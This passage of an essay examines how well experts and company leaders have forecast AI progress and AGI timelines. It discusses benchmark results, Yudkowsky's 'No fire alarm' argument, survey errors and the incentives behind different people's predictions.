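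A reader pointed out below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those AI could already solve. The forecast was still wrong, but AI's abilities had grown less than the scores suggest.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasts from the 18 months before October 2026, including his own, had underestimated AI progress. He had expected the best score on FrontierMath to be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a problem as famous as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd,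 AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though the solution had not yet been formally validated when he wrote.

### What this says about forecasts of AGI

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but Epoch's analysis is a reason to hesitate before moving all their dates for AGI earlier. Forecasters who expected machines to do every task by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected this later. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So accurate predictions of next year's scores don't show whose date for AGI is right.

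People who agree on benchmark results can still disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how strongly they think benchmark progress indicates progress towards AGI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems closer to Erdil's view. Its median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Both groups put AGI about twenty years after that. If such an expert sees AI reach the eight-hour mark in 2027 but still expects the remaining work to take twenty years, their date for AGI moves only from 2050 to 2047. It should move much further if the expert also learns that the remaining work is easier than they thought,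 for instance because models turn out to manage untidy jobs as well as tidy ones.

Whether new results should change a late AGI forecast depends on the reason for it. Someone who predicted 2060 because they thought language models would never do serious mathematics should now change their mind, but someone who chose that date because models don't learn on the job has less reason to, since higher test scores are only weak evidence that this has changed. Readers can't distinguish these reasons in surveys that publish only the median date.

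Even the AI Digest's unusually optimistic respondents greatly underestimated AI revenue. Customers pay for what is useful to them, so this revenue suggests that AI's usefulness is rising fast, not only its test scores. But much of the revenue may come from tools that only help customers' staff.

### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people shouldn't wait for experts to agree that AGI is near, because the experts won't agree until it is almost here. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks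 a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He gave several reasons to expect no such alarm for AGI:

1. Researchers judge how far off something is by how hard it would be with the tools they know.
2. The people who eventually succeed will have better tools, and most other researchers won't know how to use them yet.
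3. The goal can therefore look decades away to most experts, and even to the people about to reach it, until shortly before it happens.
4. Nobody has agreed in advance on what would show that AGI is near, so after each advance people can say that it wasn't the important one.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was a remote possibility, perhaps 10% likely. He ran the first one in 1942. Yudkowsky described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, one said that programs wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, programs improved unexpectedly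 on that test, though they still scored below 80%.

Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived, and every such invention had doubters. Measuring how often experts are wrong to dismiss an invention would also require counting the dismissals that were right, most of which are forgotten. The forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s show that experts can also predict advances far too early. Yudkowsky's cases show only that leading experts can think something is remote when it is two or three years away. AI Impacts' 2022 survey is better evidence for this, because nobody knew the outcomes when the questions were chosen.

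By 2026 one part of his argument looked right. Brockman and Huang had announced AGI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected it decades later. In February more than 100 experts said in the second International AI Safety Report that progress up to 2030 could level off, slow down, stay steady or speed up dramatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

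METR's November report comes closest to testing the argument. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls it the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote that AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 after all, but a sceptic replied that the report "is missing too much".

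However, Yudkowsky seems to have been wrong to expect that people would keep quiet about AGI for fear of looking foolish. In 2026 the heads of large companies, a member of OpenAI's board and almost half of a sample of researchers said that it was near or already here, though people still disagree about this.

This disagreement doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, because experts would probably disagree like this whether it was two years away or thirty. Yudkowsky himself said that his argument didn't show AGI was close. But the disagreement does affect how to read the Forecasting Research Institute's result, because the panel predicted when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. If agreement is as slow as Yudkowsky thinks, AGI could arrive years before the date they predicted.

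A similar problem affected another of the panel's questions. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose a "rapid progress" scenario, but the Institute reported that share as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Institute corrected the wording but said that its main findings weren't affected.

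### Testimony from people with a stake

Company leaders see unreleased models, so they may know things outsiders don't. They also raise enormous sums from investors who hope that AGI is near. Todd found that the leaders' forecasts of the last 18 months were the only ones that mostly predicted faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months.

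AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates them much lower. Of the five well-known predictions it had settled by September, one came true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of that year. Five is a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest claims and gives no credit for being nearly right. Todd's rule also favours some claims over others. A forecast about code can be late by a year, but it is hard to say how late Musk's was without knowing what he would have accepted as "smarter".

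Leaders of AI companies know things the public doesn't, but that knowledge soon becomes public. Around January 2025, Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Hassabis shortened his estimate from perhaps ten years to between three and five. Both had recently seen what reasoning models could do. Within months, anybody could use such a model and judge it themselves. Early access therefore helps leaders guess next year's products, but it helps much less in guessing whether some problem will delay AGI by a decade.

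Suppose a chief executive would say that AGI is close with a probability of 90% if it were true and 80% if it weren't. With those invented figures, hearing the statement would raise a 30% belief that AGI is near to about 33%. Evidence that outsiders can check is far more useful, but the METR report is disappointing in this respect. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data, saying that competitors could use it. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell how strong the data was. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to come back.

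The people giving these warnings have no AI models to sell, but their reputations depend partly on their forecasts. If AI starts to improve itself rapidly in 2027, Kokotajlo's best-known scenario will look prophetic. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She has a good forecasting record, having come third of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but accuracy in that survey had little to do with people's dates for AGI. Cotra also said that the debate needs much more and better evidence. These forecasters belong to a small circle of people who read and talk to one another, so ten warnings from them shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

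Established critics have the opposite problem, because someone who has doubted AI for years has a reason to play down its next success. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this the next year. In July 2025 Marcus called a forecast about mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Todd considers that forecast one of the few to have anticipated the results of 2026. It is better evidence when someone publicly changes their mind. Douglas Hofstadter, who had expected human-like AI to take hundreds of years, said in 2023 that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard.

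But critics seldom ask readers to trust them about things only they have seen. Anyone can check whether a car drives itself everywhere or an agent finishes a job, whatever they think of LeCun's motives. Marcus has told everyone how to prove him wrong, in a list of ten tasks he wrote with Brundage, whereas Brockman gave no such test when he announced the AGI era.
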